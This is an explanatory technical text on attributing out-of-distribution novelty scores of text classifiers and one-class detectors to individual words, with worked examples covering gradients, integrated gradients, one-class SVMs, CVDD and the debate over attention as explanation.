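Measuring a word's effect by deleting it requires only the detector's output. A developer who runs the classifier can also use its internal values. Many text detectors are short formulas applied to a neural classifier's outputs or embeddings. These formulas are differentiable, so a single backward pass through the network gives the effect of a small change in each word's embedding.

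### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

In terms of the logits $s_k(x)$, the classifier's raw outputs for each category $k$, the confidence score is

$$N_{\text{conf}}(x)=1-\max_k \frac{e^{s_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)}}.$$

With two categories, the score depends only on the difference between the logits, $f=s_{\text{cricket}}-s_{\text{football}}$. The score is $1/(1+e^{|f|})$, which has its maximum of 0.5 when the logits are equal.

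Suppose a classifier computes $f$ by adding word weights: +2 for "cricket", −2 for "football", +0.5 for "ball" and 0 for any unknown word. The text "rugby flyhalf ball" has $f=0.5$ and a novelty score of 0.378. Deleting "rugby" or "flyhalf" doesn't change the score. Deleting "ball" raises it to 0.5, so the leave-one-out attribution of "ball" is −0.122. In the text "cricket football", the weights cancel and the score is 0.5. Deleting "cricket" leaves strong evidence for football and lowers the score to 0.119, so "cricket" gets an attribution of +0.381. By symmetry, "football" gets the same attribution.

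The classifier has low confidence in the first text because it contains hardly any evidence for either category, and in the second because it contains strong evidence for both. When evidence is missing, a faithful attribution may give the new word a score of zero, because the word had no effect. When evidence conflicts, the largest attributions go to familiar words. If all the attributions for a flagged text are zero or negative, the text probably lacks the words the classifier depends on, and highlighting cannot show missing words.

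Chen, Du and Ji (2022), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, found conflicting evidence in real text classifiers. They applied leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values to BERT and RoBERTa on film reviews, toxic comments and senators' tweets. In one review, the model predicted "positive" with 69% confidence, and deleting two words, "dreadful" and "hard", raised this to 93%. Across 1,000 test texts per dataset, confidence also rose when they deleted the words that most reduced it (ten per film review, five per comment or tweet). Many of these words normally support the other label, such as "great" in a review classified as negative. Negations such as "not" were also common.

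Confidence rises partly because both methods select words whose removal raises it. Chen and colleagues plot the result against the original confidence rather than the confidence after random deletions, although they cite earlier work in which confidence increased as the input got shorter. Their texts also came from the same datasets as the training data. The study therefore supports the conflicting-evidence account for familiar texts, but it did not test missing evidence in new ones.

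### Explaining the score instead of the category

Most explanation software explains the predicted category by default. For "rugby flyhalf ball", it would highlight "ball" as the reason for predicting cricket. A user who took this as the reason the text was flagged as novel would be wrong, because "ball" made the text look more familiar.

Reversing the sign of an attribution for the predicted category's probability fixes this for the confidence score, but not for other scores, so the developer should differentiate the novelty score itself. Perturbation methods should likewise measure changes in that score. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) notes that in Shapley methods, the choice of value function determines which aspect of uncertainty the attributions explain. Existing work has used cross-entropy, the width of prediction intervals and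 the variance of predictions, among others. Two correct attributions can therefore disagree because they explain different quantities.

### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Let $e_i$ be the embedding of word $i$ before the network's first layer. Gradient times input multiplies this vector by the slope of the novelty score:

$$a_i=e_i\cdot\frac{\partial N}{\partial e_i}.$$

The dot product sums the contributions of the vector's coordinates into one number per word. The method takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is. In "rugby flyhalf ball", the score falls by 0.235 per unit of $f$, and "ball" has a weight of 0.5, so the word's attribution is −0.118. This is close to the leave-one-out value of −0.122.

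The approximation fails where the score has levelled off. Suppose a text contains "cricket" four times and each occurrence counts, so $f=8$. The novelty score is 0.0003, almost 0.5 below that of an empty text. But the slope there is nearly zero, so the approximation attributes a total of only −0.003 to the four occurrences.

Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a reference $r$ to the text:

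$$a_i=(e_i-r_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial N\big(r+\alpha(e-r)\big)}{\partial e_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $e$ stands for all the word embeddings together, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the text. The attributions satisfy completeness, apart from a small error from using a finite number of steps. With an empty reference, each occurrence of "cricket" gets an attribution of −0.125.

*Token Prediction as Implicit Classification to Identify LLM-Generated Text* (2023) used this method to explain the predictions of a classifier that identifies machine-written text. It used 100 steps and a reference of padding tokens, which carry no content. To explain a flag, a developer would follow the same procedure but differentiate the novelty score instead. Unlike leave-one-out, the method needs no extra detector calls for a longer text.

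More steps do not help with "cricket football", however. The confidence formula takes the larger of two probabilities, and here they are equal all the way from the empty text. If the software treats cricket as the winner of the tie, "cricket" gets −0.5 and "football" gets +0.5. If it picks football, the signs are reversed. Entropy, another common measure of uncertainty, has no such kink:

$$H(x)=-\sum_k p(k\mid x)\log p(k\mid x).$$

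Integrated gradients of the entropy gives both words zero. This correctly divides the difference in entropy between the text and an empty one, which is zero because both have the maximum entropy. But it doesn't explain why the text scored higher than an ordinary report.

### A reference with low novelty

The usual advice on choosing a reference for integrated gradients makes this problem worse. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) recommends a reference that produces a high-entropy prediction, so that the path leads from uncertainty to certainty. That suits an explanation of why the classifier chose a category. To explain uncertainty, the path needs to start from a text that the classifier finds easy and lead toward uncertainty.

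If the reference for "cricket football" is "cricket" followed by padding, the novelty score rises from 0.119 to 0.5 along the path, and "football" gets the whole +0.381. If the reference is padding followed by "football", "cricket" gets that increase instead. Both attributions are defensible, since each word is surprising in a report about the other sport.

One possible reference for "rugby flyhalf ball" is "cricket", padding and "ball", which has a score of 0.076. With this reference, "rugby" replaces "cricket" and gets +0.302, although deleting "rugby" has no effect on the score. Any other unknown word in that position would get the same value. The value measures the loss of "cricket", so a display should show the reference alongside the highlighted word.

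Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, developed this idea for images. Simply applying integrated gradients to the entropy worked poorly in their tests. The usual black reference gives black pixels no attribution, and the path passes through images unlike any in the training data. For each image, they instead searched for a similar one that the classifier puts in the same category with almost no uncertainty. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short vectors and reconstructs them. They looked for a vector $v$ that minimises

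$$d\big(\psi(v),x\big)+\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j^2,$$

where $\psi(v)$ is the reconstructed image, $d$ measures its difference from $x$, and $m$ is the length of $v$. The classifier also has to be almost certain about $\psi(v)$. The second term keeps the vector in the region where the autoencoder produces normal images. The path also runs through the compressed vectors, so the intermediate images stay realistic. Because the reference has almost no entropy, the attributions account for nearly all of the entropy of the original.

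Perez and colleagues tested their method on images of digits, clothing and faces by blurring pixels in order of attribution and tracking the entropy. It outperformed adaptations of LIME, SHAP and plain integrated gradients. The new reference with a straight path worked fairly well on simple greyscale images but less well on faces, so changing the reference and changing the path both mattered.

These results do not transfer directly to text. A point halfway between the embeddings of "cricket" and "rugby" does not correspond to any word, and compressing and rebuilding a long report would probably change far more than the words of interest. A similar training text that the classifier labels with high confidence would be a simpler reference, although its words would not line up with those of the flagged report.

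*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) computes an input's novelty score from its distance to counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the input that would get a different prediction. The same counterfactuals also explain the score, with no extra computation. For text, such an explanation could be a short list of word substitutions instead of a number for every word.

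### How energy and distance change the answer

The energy score uses the overall size of the logits as well as their differences:

$$N_{\text{energy}}(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{s_k(x)}.$$

Adding 1 to every logit lowers the energy score by 1 but leaves the confidence score unchanged. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial N_{\text{energy}}}{\partial e_i}=-\sum_k p(k\mid x)\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial e_i},$$

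so a word that raises any of the logits, and lowers none, makes the text look more familiar. Conflict between categories does not raise the score.

The distance score $N_{\text{dist}}(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the text's embedding $z$ to the nearest category, $k^*$. Its gradient with respect to $z$ is $2\Sigma_{k^*}^{-1}(z-\mu_{k^*})$, where $\mu_{k^*}$ and $\Sigma_{k^*}$ are that category's mean and covariance. The chain rule then gives the gradient for each word. The distance score can depend on parts of the embedding that don't affect the classifier's prediction.

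To compare the three, suppose "cricket" adds 2 to the cricket logit, "football" adds 2 to the football logit and "ball" adds 0.5 to the cricket logit. The embedding consists of the two logits and a third coordinate that does not affect them. "Rugby" adds 2 to this coordinate and "flyhalf" adds 1. A pretrained network can have such a coordinate because its general training text included the word "rugby", even if the classifier's own training data did not. The category means are (2, 0, 0) for cricket and (0, 2, 0) for football, and the covariance is the identity matrix. The table gives the novelty scores and leave-one-out attributions.

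| | Confidence | Energy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score of "rugby flyhalf ball"** | 0.378 | −0.974 | 11.25 |
| rugby | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| flyhalf | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| ball | −0.122 | −0.281 | −1.75 |
| **Score of "cricket football"** | 0.5 | −2.693 | 4 |
| cricket | +0.381 | −0.566 | +4 |
| football | +0.381 | −0.566 | +4 |

Only the distance score gives the new words positive attributions. The energy score distinguishes missing evidence from conflicting evidence, but it ranks "cricket football" as more familiar than "cricket" alone (−2.127). Developers who want to highlight new topic words therefore have a reason to prefer the distance score, as long as the chosen layer still represents those words differently from familiar ones.

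Better highlights do not guarantee better detection, though. *GAIA* (2023) compared these scores on images, with the threshold at the usual 95%. For a ResNet34 network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the confidence score missed 50.6% of OOD images, energy 39.8% and Mahalanobis distance 29.0%. With 1,000 ImageNet categories and a different network, distance missed the most, at 81.7%, against 77.0% for confidence and 71.0% for energy.

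### Why one word's effect spreads to its neighbours

When a distance detector averages the token vectors, its score splits exactly into one term per token. If $z_1,\dots,z_T$ are the token vectors, $\bar z$ is their average, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ belong to the nearest category, then

$$N_{\text{dist}}(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{T}\,(z_t-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar z-\mu).$$

This works because $\bar z-\mu$ is the average of the vectors $z_t-\mu$. A token gets a positive value if it deviates from the training data in roughly the same direction as the text as a whole. Integrated gradients gives exactly these terms if every token vector in the reference equals $\mu$ and the nearest category does not change along the path. Gradient times input, measured from the same reference, gives twice these values because the distance is squared.

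In the earlier example of an article with eight ordinary sentences and two tweets, leave-one-out gave the ordinary sentences negative attributions. The formula gives each tweet 0.5 and each ordinary sentence 0, so the attributions add up to the article's score of 1.

However, these terms belong to positions in the network's output, where each token's vector already contains information about its neighbours. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) explains that this comes from self-attention, which updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of all tokens' vectors.

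Suppose the words in "the rugby ball" start with values of 0, 4 and 0 on a single coordinate, and the training mean is 0. One layer of attention gives each word half of its own value plus a quarter of each of the other two. The output values are 1, 2 and 1, their average is 4/3, and the squared distance from the training mean is 1.78. Dividing that distance by output position gives 0.89 to "rugby" and 0.44 each to "the" and "ball", so half of the novelty score goes to two words whose input values equal the training mean. Carrying the score back through the attention layer to the input values assigns the full 1.78 to "rugby".

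Attributions should therefore be traced back to the input embeddings, before any mixing. This is also the only option when the detector uses only the vector of a special first token, as many BERT detectors do, because all the novelty is then at a single output position. In a real network, the attention weights depend on the words. For example, replacing "rugby" changes the attention weight from "ball" to "the", so no exact division like the one above exists.

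Sometimes no small set of words may account for a text's novelty. Hofmann and colleagues examined one generated summary from each of four OOD datasets and plotted the weights that their detector's attention pooling gave to the tokens. Reading the summaries, they found it hard to trace the novelty to one token or a few. Four summaries are little evidence, but the same detector separated novel from familiar summaries with an average AUROC of 96.39%, so poor detection probably doesn't explain the difficulty.

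*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* combines distances from all the layers of a network, which can make the score harder to attribute to individual words. If the combined score is an average, the developer can average the word attributions too. If it comes from an isolation forest, a collection of random decision trees, it changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the developer has to delete words and measure how the score changes.

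In *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*, Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023) turned each of BERT's 144 attention maps into a graph of tokens and recorded how clusters and loops appear as weaker links are added. With politics and entertainment news as the in-distribution texts, Mahalanobis distance on these features detected film reviews with an AUROC of 0.940, compared with 0.799 for the first token's vector. The method performed poorly on texts closer to the training data, such as business news from the same site. Because a loop in a graph belongs to several tokens at once, there is no natural way to divide the score among words.

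### Attention weights and other internal signals

Attention weights look like ready-made word scores, because each token has one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews the case against using them this way: quite different attention patterns can produce almost the same prediction. It also describes attention rollout, which combines the weights across $L$ layers:

$$\tilde A=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(\ell)}+I\big),$$

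where $A^{(\ell)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, which accounts for the information a token keeps from the previous layer. The novelty score does not appear in this formula. Rollout would therefore highlight the same words for the confidence, energy and distance scores, even though the table above shows that their attributions can have opposite signs.

Relevance propagation, which the same review covers, starts from the output and divides it backwards through each layer's attention and feed-forward parts, keeping the total constant. Existing versions start from a category's score. A version for novelty would have to start from $N(x)$ and would need a rule for dividing it backwards through the final formula, such as a distance.

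*CUE* (2023) directly addresses uncertainty in text classifiers. It searches for the internal dimensions that most affect the uncertainty, combines them into a vector $r$, and scores token $j$ by the inner product $\langle r,e_j\rangle$ with the token's representation $e_j$. This score measures how similar the token is to the direction associated with uncertainty. A token can score high and still have little effect on the uncertainty, for instance because another word duplicates it, and the token scores need not add up to the uncertainty.

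*Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (2025) also uses internal directions, but to describe groups of inputs. It separates inputs by whether the model's predictions are certain or uncertain, then finds concepts (directions in the model's internal space) that distinguish the two groups. It also maps where each concept occurs in the input. This could help a developer find what hundreds of flagged reports have in common.

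Another source of uncertainty scores is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Running the classifier several times with dropout gives a range of predictions, and their variance can serve as a novelty score. *UAT-LITE* (2026) applies dropout at the embedding layer to estimate each token's uncertainty, then uses these estimates to adjust the attention. It also divides the predictive uncertainty among the network's layers, which shows where in the network the uncertainty accumulates but doesn't identify the words that caused it.

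*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu et al., 2026) uses a related method that does produce a value for each feature. The method attributes the prediction in every run and takes the variance of each feature's attribution across runs. But the variance of a sum also includes the covariances between its terms, which this method leaves out. Suppose two words get +1 and −1 in one run and −1 and +1 in the next. The prediction is the same both times, so its variance is zero, yet each word gets an uncertainty attribution of 1. The values are also never negative, so they cannot show which words made a text look familiar.

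Schiller and colleagues tested combinations of these methods on a table of wine measurements and on images of digits, but not on text. Gradient-based attributions were more repeatable than perturbation-based ones, but the methods often disagreed with each other.

A developer with labelled examples can train a model to predict uncertainty token by token. *Reverse Probing* (2026) does this for generated summaries of hospital stays. One of its features is the drop in entropy when the language model can use the patient's record as well as the preceding words:

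$$\Delta H=H(\mathbf p^{-})-H(\mathbf p),$$

where $\mathbf p^{-}$ and $\mathbf p$ are the predicted token probabilities without and with the record. A value near zero means that the preceding words alone settled the choice of token, so the token may be fluent but unsupported. The method scores words that a model has written, not the input to a classifier. Its need for labelled examples is also a serious obstacle for novelty detection, where the texts of interest are the ones that nobody anticipated.

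### Irregular gradients as a sign of novelty

The methods above assume that gradients remain informative when the input is out-of-distribution (OOD). *GAIA* gives a reason to doubt this, and uses the way gradients change on OOD inputs to detect them. Like many explanation methods for images, it computes gradients of the predicted category's logit with respect to the network's internal feature maps. Many of these gradients were exactly zero for in-distribution images, but far fewer were for OOD images. A zero gradient means that that part of the network had no local influence on the prediction.

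One version of the detector measures the share of non-zero gradients in each channel $c$ of each layer $\ell$:

$$q_{\ell c}=\frac{\text{number of positions with a non-zero gradient}}{\text{number of positions}}.$$

The novelty score is then $\sqrt{\sum_{\ell,c} q_{\ell c}^2}$. A second version uses the average gradient in each channel, which tended to be more extreme for OOD images. Neither version needs training or examples of novel inputs.

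On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet34 network, the first version missed 3.3% of OOD images, while the best existing method in the comparison missed 26.4%. With 100 categories, the figures were 29.1% and 74.5%. On ImageNet, however, the second version missed 37.4%, more than the 32.2% missed by a method that prunes the network's activations. The signal was strongest near the output. On CIFAR-10, the method missed 57.2% of OOD images when it used only the first of the network's four blocks, and 6.4% when it used only the last.

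*GAIA* interprets the dense gradients as a sign that explanations of OOD images are messy and unreliable. The gradients of a novelty score are open to the same concern, because scores such as confidence and energy depend on the same logits. For a feature map $A$,

$$\frac{\partial N}{\partial A}=\sum_k\frac{\partial N}{\partial s_k}\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial A},$$

so irregularities in the logits' gradients can carry over to the attribution. But the detection results do not show that these attributions are wrong. A dense gradient may accurately describe a network that responds weakly to almost everything in an unfamiliar image. Distinguishing the two possibilities would require changing the highlighted features and measuring the effect on the score, and *GAIA* used the gradients for detection only.

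There is also little reason to expect the same pattern in text. The ResNets use an activation function that outputs exactly zero for negative inputs, which blocks the gradient there. BERT uses a smooth function, so exact zeros would be rare even for familiar texts. *GAIA* reports poorer performance on image transformers and suggests studying their attention matrices instead.

A developer can check the gradient attributions for a flagged text by deleting the highest-ranked words one at a time and rescoring the text. The results can disagree with the attributions even when the gradients are correct, because redundant words may have no effect when deleted separately and a different reference can change an attribution's sign. But if deleting a word with a large positive attribution never lowers the score, whether alone or with its likely duplicates, the highlight needs another explanation before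 anyone acts on it.

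## Distance from normal documents in one-class models

The scores in the previous section need a classifier trained on labelled categories, but a forum moderator may have no categories, only thousands of ordinary comments. One-class models suit this situation because they learn from normal texts alone and score a new text by its distance from them. An attribution can therefore also cover words that the normal texts contain and the new text lacks.

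### The one-class SVM

During training, the one-class support vector machine (SVM) selects some of the normal documents as support vectors, $u_1,\dots,u_m$, and gives each a positive weight $\alpha_j$. The weights sum to 1. Support vectors lie on or beyond the edge of the region that the model treats as normal, so they are borderline documents rather than typical ones. A setting called $\nu$ controls how large a share of the training documents may fall outside that region. The model compares a new document with every support vector:

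$$g(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-u_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The exponential is a Gaussian kernel, a similarity that equals 1 for identical documents and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how fast it falls. If each document is a vector with a 1 for every vocabulary word it contains and a 0 for every word it lacks, the squared distance between two documents is the number of words that appear in only one of them.

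Familiar texts have a high $g$, so a novelty score has to fall as $g$ rises. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, 2018) uses $N(x)=-\log g(x)$. The score $1-g(x)$ would rank texts the same way, but it would hardly distinguish between very novel ones. With one support vector and $\sigma=1$, texts at squared distances of 16 and 36 would score 0.9997 and almost exactly 1. The logarithm gives them 8 and 18, so the second text has a larger score to divide among its words.

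### From the score to the words

With a linear kernel, $g$ is a weighted sum of word features, and a developer can read off each word's weight. The Gaussian kernel has no such weights. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore rewrite the detector as a two-layer neural network that produces exactly the same score:

$$h_j=-\log\alpha_j+\frac{\|x-u_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad N(x)=-\log\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{-h_j}.$$

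The first layer computes an adjusted distance to each support vector. The second layer takes a soft minimum of these distances, which is close to the smallest one but also depends somewhat on every other nearby vector. A minimum suits novelty because a text is novel only if it is far from all normal documents.

They then carry the score backwards through both layers, using a method called deep Taylor decomposition. Support vector $j$ first receives the share $p_jN(x)$, where

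$$p_j=\frac{e^{-h_j}}{\sum_{l}e^{-h_l}}.$$

Each vector then passes its share on to the words in which it differs from the document. This second step uses integrated gradients along the line between the two, which has an exact solution here. The attribution of word $i$ is

$$a_i=\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_j\,\min\!\left(N(x),\frac{\|x-u_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\frac{(x_i-u_{ji})^2}{\|x-u_j\|^2}.$$

If the distance term is smaller than $N(x)$, the differences between the two documents cannot account for the vector's whole share, and the rest stays unassigned.

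For example, suppose the support vectors are {the, page, edit} and {the, page, source}, each with a weight of 0.5, and $\sigma=1$. The new document is {idiot, page, edit}. It differs from the first vector in two words and from the second in four. The similarities are $e^{-1}=0.368$ and $e^{-2}=0.135$, so $g=0.252$ and the novelty score is 1.380.

The first vector has $p=0.731$ and a distance term of 1, so it passes on 0.731, half to "idiot" and half to "the". The second has $p=0.269$ and a distance term of 2. Because 2 is more than the score of 1.380, the score is used instead, and the vector passes on $0.269\times1.380=0.371$, a quarter to each of its four words. The last column of the table gives the leave-one-out value or, for a word absent from the document, the score minus the score with that word added.

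| Word | In the document? | From the first vector | From the second vector | Attribution | Effect of deleting or adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | yes | 0.366 | 0.093 | 0.458 | +0.50 |
| the | no | 0.366 | 0.093 | 0.458 | +0.50 |
| edit | yes | 0 | 0.093 | 0.093 | −0.12 |
| source | no | 0 | 0.093 | 0.093 | −0.12 |
| page | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

The attributions sum to 1.102, which leaves 0.278 unassigned. This remainder comes from the first vector. A document identical to that vector would still score 0.380, because half of the weight belongs to the other vector. The remainder is therefore $0.731\times0.380=0.278$.

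For "idiot" and "the", the attribution is close to the effect of changing the word. For "edit" and "source", the two differ in sign. Deleting "edit" would raise the score to 1.5 by moving the document away from its closest normal neighbour, and the word has a positive attribution only because the second vector lacks it. The formula cannot produce negative values, so it cannot identify words that made the document look familiar. "Page", for example, gets zero, although deleting it would raise the score by 0.50. A user who wants to find such words also needs leave-one-out.

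Using the gradient for attribution is simpler, but Kauffmann and colleagues point out that it vanishes midway between groups of normal documents, where novelty is at a local peak. Comparing the document only with its nearest support vector is also simpler and avoids this problem, but the attributions then jump whenever a small change in the text makes another vector the nearest, whereas the shares $p_j$ change smoothly.

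For familiar texts, they recommend showing the most similar support vectors rather than individual words. If a text is identical to a normal document, no word stands out as the reason for the match. Showing the support vectors would also help with flagged texts, because a reader could see which normal documents contain a word the text lacks, such as "the".

### Personal attacks and absent words

Kauffmann and colleagues demonstrated their method on Wikipedia comments that up to ten annotators had labelled as neutral or personal attacks. They trained the SVM only on comments that no annotator labelled as an attack. They represented each comment by the word stems it contained, using only stems found in at least five documents. They kept common words such as "the", gave rare words no extra weight, and set $\nu$ to 0.3 and $\sigma$ to 10.

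One of their two examples is a sarcastic comment about "another idiot who can't spell". Its top stems are "fantast", "idiot", "mod", "sweet" and "tear", and its top absent words are "the", "to", "and", "of" and "is". The other is a complaint about a removed link. Its top stems are "toilet", "gordon", "authent", "excus" and "credibl", and its absent words include "and", "this" and "articl".

"Fantastic" ranks first because it is rare in neutral comments. The word is used ironically, but Kauffmann and colleagues reject the idea that the model detected the irony, since its input only records which words are present.

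The formula shows how strongly rarity determines the ranking. For support vectors whose distance term is no larger than the score, it simplifies to

$$a_i=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}p_j(x_i-u_{ji})^2.$$

Each word's attribution is a weighted share of the support vectors, divided by $2\sigma^2$. For a word in the comment, it is the share that lack the word. For an absent word, it is the share that contain it. With $\sigma=10$, no word can get more than 0.005. A word found in 1 of every 1,000 support vectors gets 0.004995, and one found in 1 of every 100 gets 0.00495, so small differences in frequency determine the order of the top-ranked words. If 90% of the support vectors contain "the", its absence gets 0.0045, almost as much as the presence of an insult. Counting the normal comments that contain each word would probably produce a similar list.

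The wide bandwidth adds to this effect. According to the paper, $\sigma=10$ reflects an expected difference of about 10 terms between similar documents. But with binary features, 10 differing terms give a squared distance of 10 and a similarity of $e^{-0.05}=0.95$. Even 100 differing terms reduce the similarity only to 0.61. Near and distant support vectors therefore count almost equally, and the explanation compares the comment with a broad average rather than with its closest neighbours.

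Words absent from a comment can also account for most of its score. Suppose a comment has 15 different words, a support vector has 40, and they share 5. Then 10 words appear only in the comment and 35 only in the support vector, so 78% of this vector's contribution is attributed to absent words. Colouring only the words in the comment would leave out most of the explanation. A short comment also lacks many common words because it is short, so these attributions may reflect its length more than its content.

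Completely new words have the opposite problem. A stem found in fewer than five documents has no feature in this model, so it gets a score of zero, as "rugby" did earlier.

A different distance measure can change how much rare words count relative to absent ones. A Gaussian model with a separate variance for each word divides each squared deviation by twice the variance. A word found in 0.1% of normal documents would score 499.5 when present, while a word found in 90% would score 4.5 when absent. Kauffmann and colleagues object that learned variances distort the natural distances between inputs. In their test with pairs of digit images, such a model was largely insensitive to unusual digits in the half of the picture where a digit normally appeared. For text, though, the distortion might help, because it would rank new topic words far above missing function words.

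The evidence on text consists of these two comments, which don't measure how accurate the word attributions are. The paper's quantitative tests, including a deletion test adapted to novelty scores, used images. The abstract of the journal version, Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon's *Towards explaining anomalies* (2020), mentions only image data, and Yuan and Wu also list the method under images.

Applying the method to current detectors would take an extra step, because many of them use embeddings instead of word lists. Xiao and Fan, for example, combined ten general-purpose detectors with 33 types of embedding. Decomposing a one-class SVM in such a pipeline assigns the score to the coordinates of the embedding, and the developer then has to trace those contributions back through the embedding model to the words.

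### CVDD and its attention weights

Context Vector Data Description (CVDD) is a one-class method designed for text. Ruff, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Attentive, Multi-Context One-Class Classification for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection on Text*, start from pretrained word vectors $h_1,\dots,h_T$. The model learns $r$ attention heads, each of which gives the words positive weights $w_{ki}$ that sum to 1. It also learns a context vector $c_k$ for each head. The novelty score is the average cosine distance between the context vectors and the weighted averages of the words:

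$$m_k=\sum_{i=1}^{T}w_{ki}h_i,\qquad N(x)=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r}\frac{1-\cos(c_k,m_k)}{2}.$$

Training brings the averages of normal texts close to the context vectors, while a penalty keeps the context vectors different from one another, so each context tends to represent a recurring theme. Ruff and colleagues trained a model with ten contexts on 25,000 film reviews, without sentiment labels. The top words were "great" and "excellent" for one context, "awful" and "downright" for another, and "plot" and "characters" for a third.

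Ruff and colleagues highlighted words by their attention weights to explain why a review was normal, not why one was novel. Training adjusts the attention heads to give more weight to words that bring normal texts close to the context vectors, so in a novel text the most familiar words may well get the most weight. A weight also shows how much a word counts in the average, but not whether the word moves the average towards the context vector or away from it.

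The score itself can answer that question. Because the weights sum to 1, the distance for one context splits exactly into a term for each word (leaving out the subscript $k$):

$$\frac{1-\cos(c,m)}{2}=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{w_i}{2}\left(1-\frac{c\cdot h_i}{\|c\|\,\|m\|}\right).$$

Suppose the context vector is (1, 0), and a text consists of "match" at (1, 0) with an attention weight of 0.8 and "scrum" at (0, 1) with a weight of 0.2. The novelty score is 0.015, to which "match" contributes −0.085 and "scrum" contributes +0.100. Attention would highlight "match" four times as strongly as "scrum", even though only "scrum" raises the score.

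GloVe and fastText assign each word a fixed vector, so an unusual word does not change the vectors of its neighbours as it does in a transformer. Ruff and colleagues also tried BERT but found no improvement that justified the extra computation.

The weights cannot show the influence of punctuation, numbers, common function words or any word of fewer than three letters, because preprocessing removed them. A change of style may consist largely of these features. A word found in every training text could also attract all the attention, which would give every text the same vector and score. The paper suggests using this effect to find repeated material, such as a shared header, that a developer should remove before training.

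CVDD's detection performance also varied between datasets. Ruff and colleagues trained on one topic at a time and treated the others as novel. With GloVe vectors and ten contexts, CVDD's AUROC averaged 93.4% over seven Reuters topics, about the same as a one-class SVM applied to the plain average of the word vectors (93.3%). On six groups of newsgroup posts, CVDD averaged 62.8% and the SVM 71.4%. CVDD reached only 53.3% on posts about recreation, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

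### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output, mostly in work on classifiers. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two expectations in *Attention is not Explanation*. If the weights explain a prediction, they should rank words much as gradients and leave-one-out do, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

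Neither expectation held consistently for BiLSTMs, networks that read a text in both directions and mix information between words before applying attention. Jain and Wallace used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well attention agreed with gradients. Across seven text classification datasets, the average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. In one negative film review, Jain and Wallace moved the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction.

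Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the second test. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without using the part of the network that computes them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding another set of weights shows only that the original explanation is not unique.

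To test whether the attention weights carry useful information, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred them to a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. On film reviews, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with weights from a trained BiLSTM. It was 0.700 with weights from a second BiLSTM, trained to make similar predictions with different attention. But on records of patients with anaemia, the second BiLSTM's weights did as well as the first's (0.932 and 0.931).

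They also found that attention barely helps on some tasks. Giving every word the same weight in a classifier for baseball and hockey posts lowered F1 only from 0.942 to 0.934. In such cases, the learned weights can explain very little.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) objects on practical grounds that a developer who wants faithful values has little reason to use attention, because methods designed to measure the importance of input words already exist. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied whether attention increased people's trust in and reliance on the model in tasks where it does agree with measured importance. They concluded that attention still could not serve as an explanation. According to the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), the debate is unlikely to end soon.

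CVDD with fixed word vectors most resembles the simplest models that Jain and Wallace tested, which average word vectors without mixing them first. Agreement with gradients was much higher for these models on the same seven datasets, at 0.65 to 0.81. But the comparison used only the size of each gradient, and novelty attribution also needs the sign, because "match" and "scrum" move the score in opposite directions.

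The one-class SVM on plain averages is also a rough test of CVDD with equal weights, although its scoring method differs too. It did better than CVDD on newsgroup posts, which gives little reason to think the learned weights were necessary there. A developer can avoid much of the dispute by showing the exact terms of the CVDD score, or leave-one-out values, instead of the attention weights.

### Later one-class methods

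*DATE* (2021) introduced a detector for text that learns by spotting replaced words. During training, a generator replaces some of the tokens in normal texts, and the detector learns to tell replacements from originals. To score a new text, the detector reads it unaltered and estimates the probability that each token is original. Oriented so that higher means more novel, the score is

$$N(x)=1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\text{ is original}).$$

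This score is already an average over tokens, and Manolache (2021) argues in *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text* that the token scores make the results interpretable. In tests on 20 Newsgroups, the method outperformed CVDD by 13.5% and the one-class SVM by 11.7%. But it uses a transformer, so an odd word can also lower the probabilities of its neighbours.

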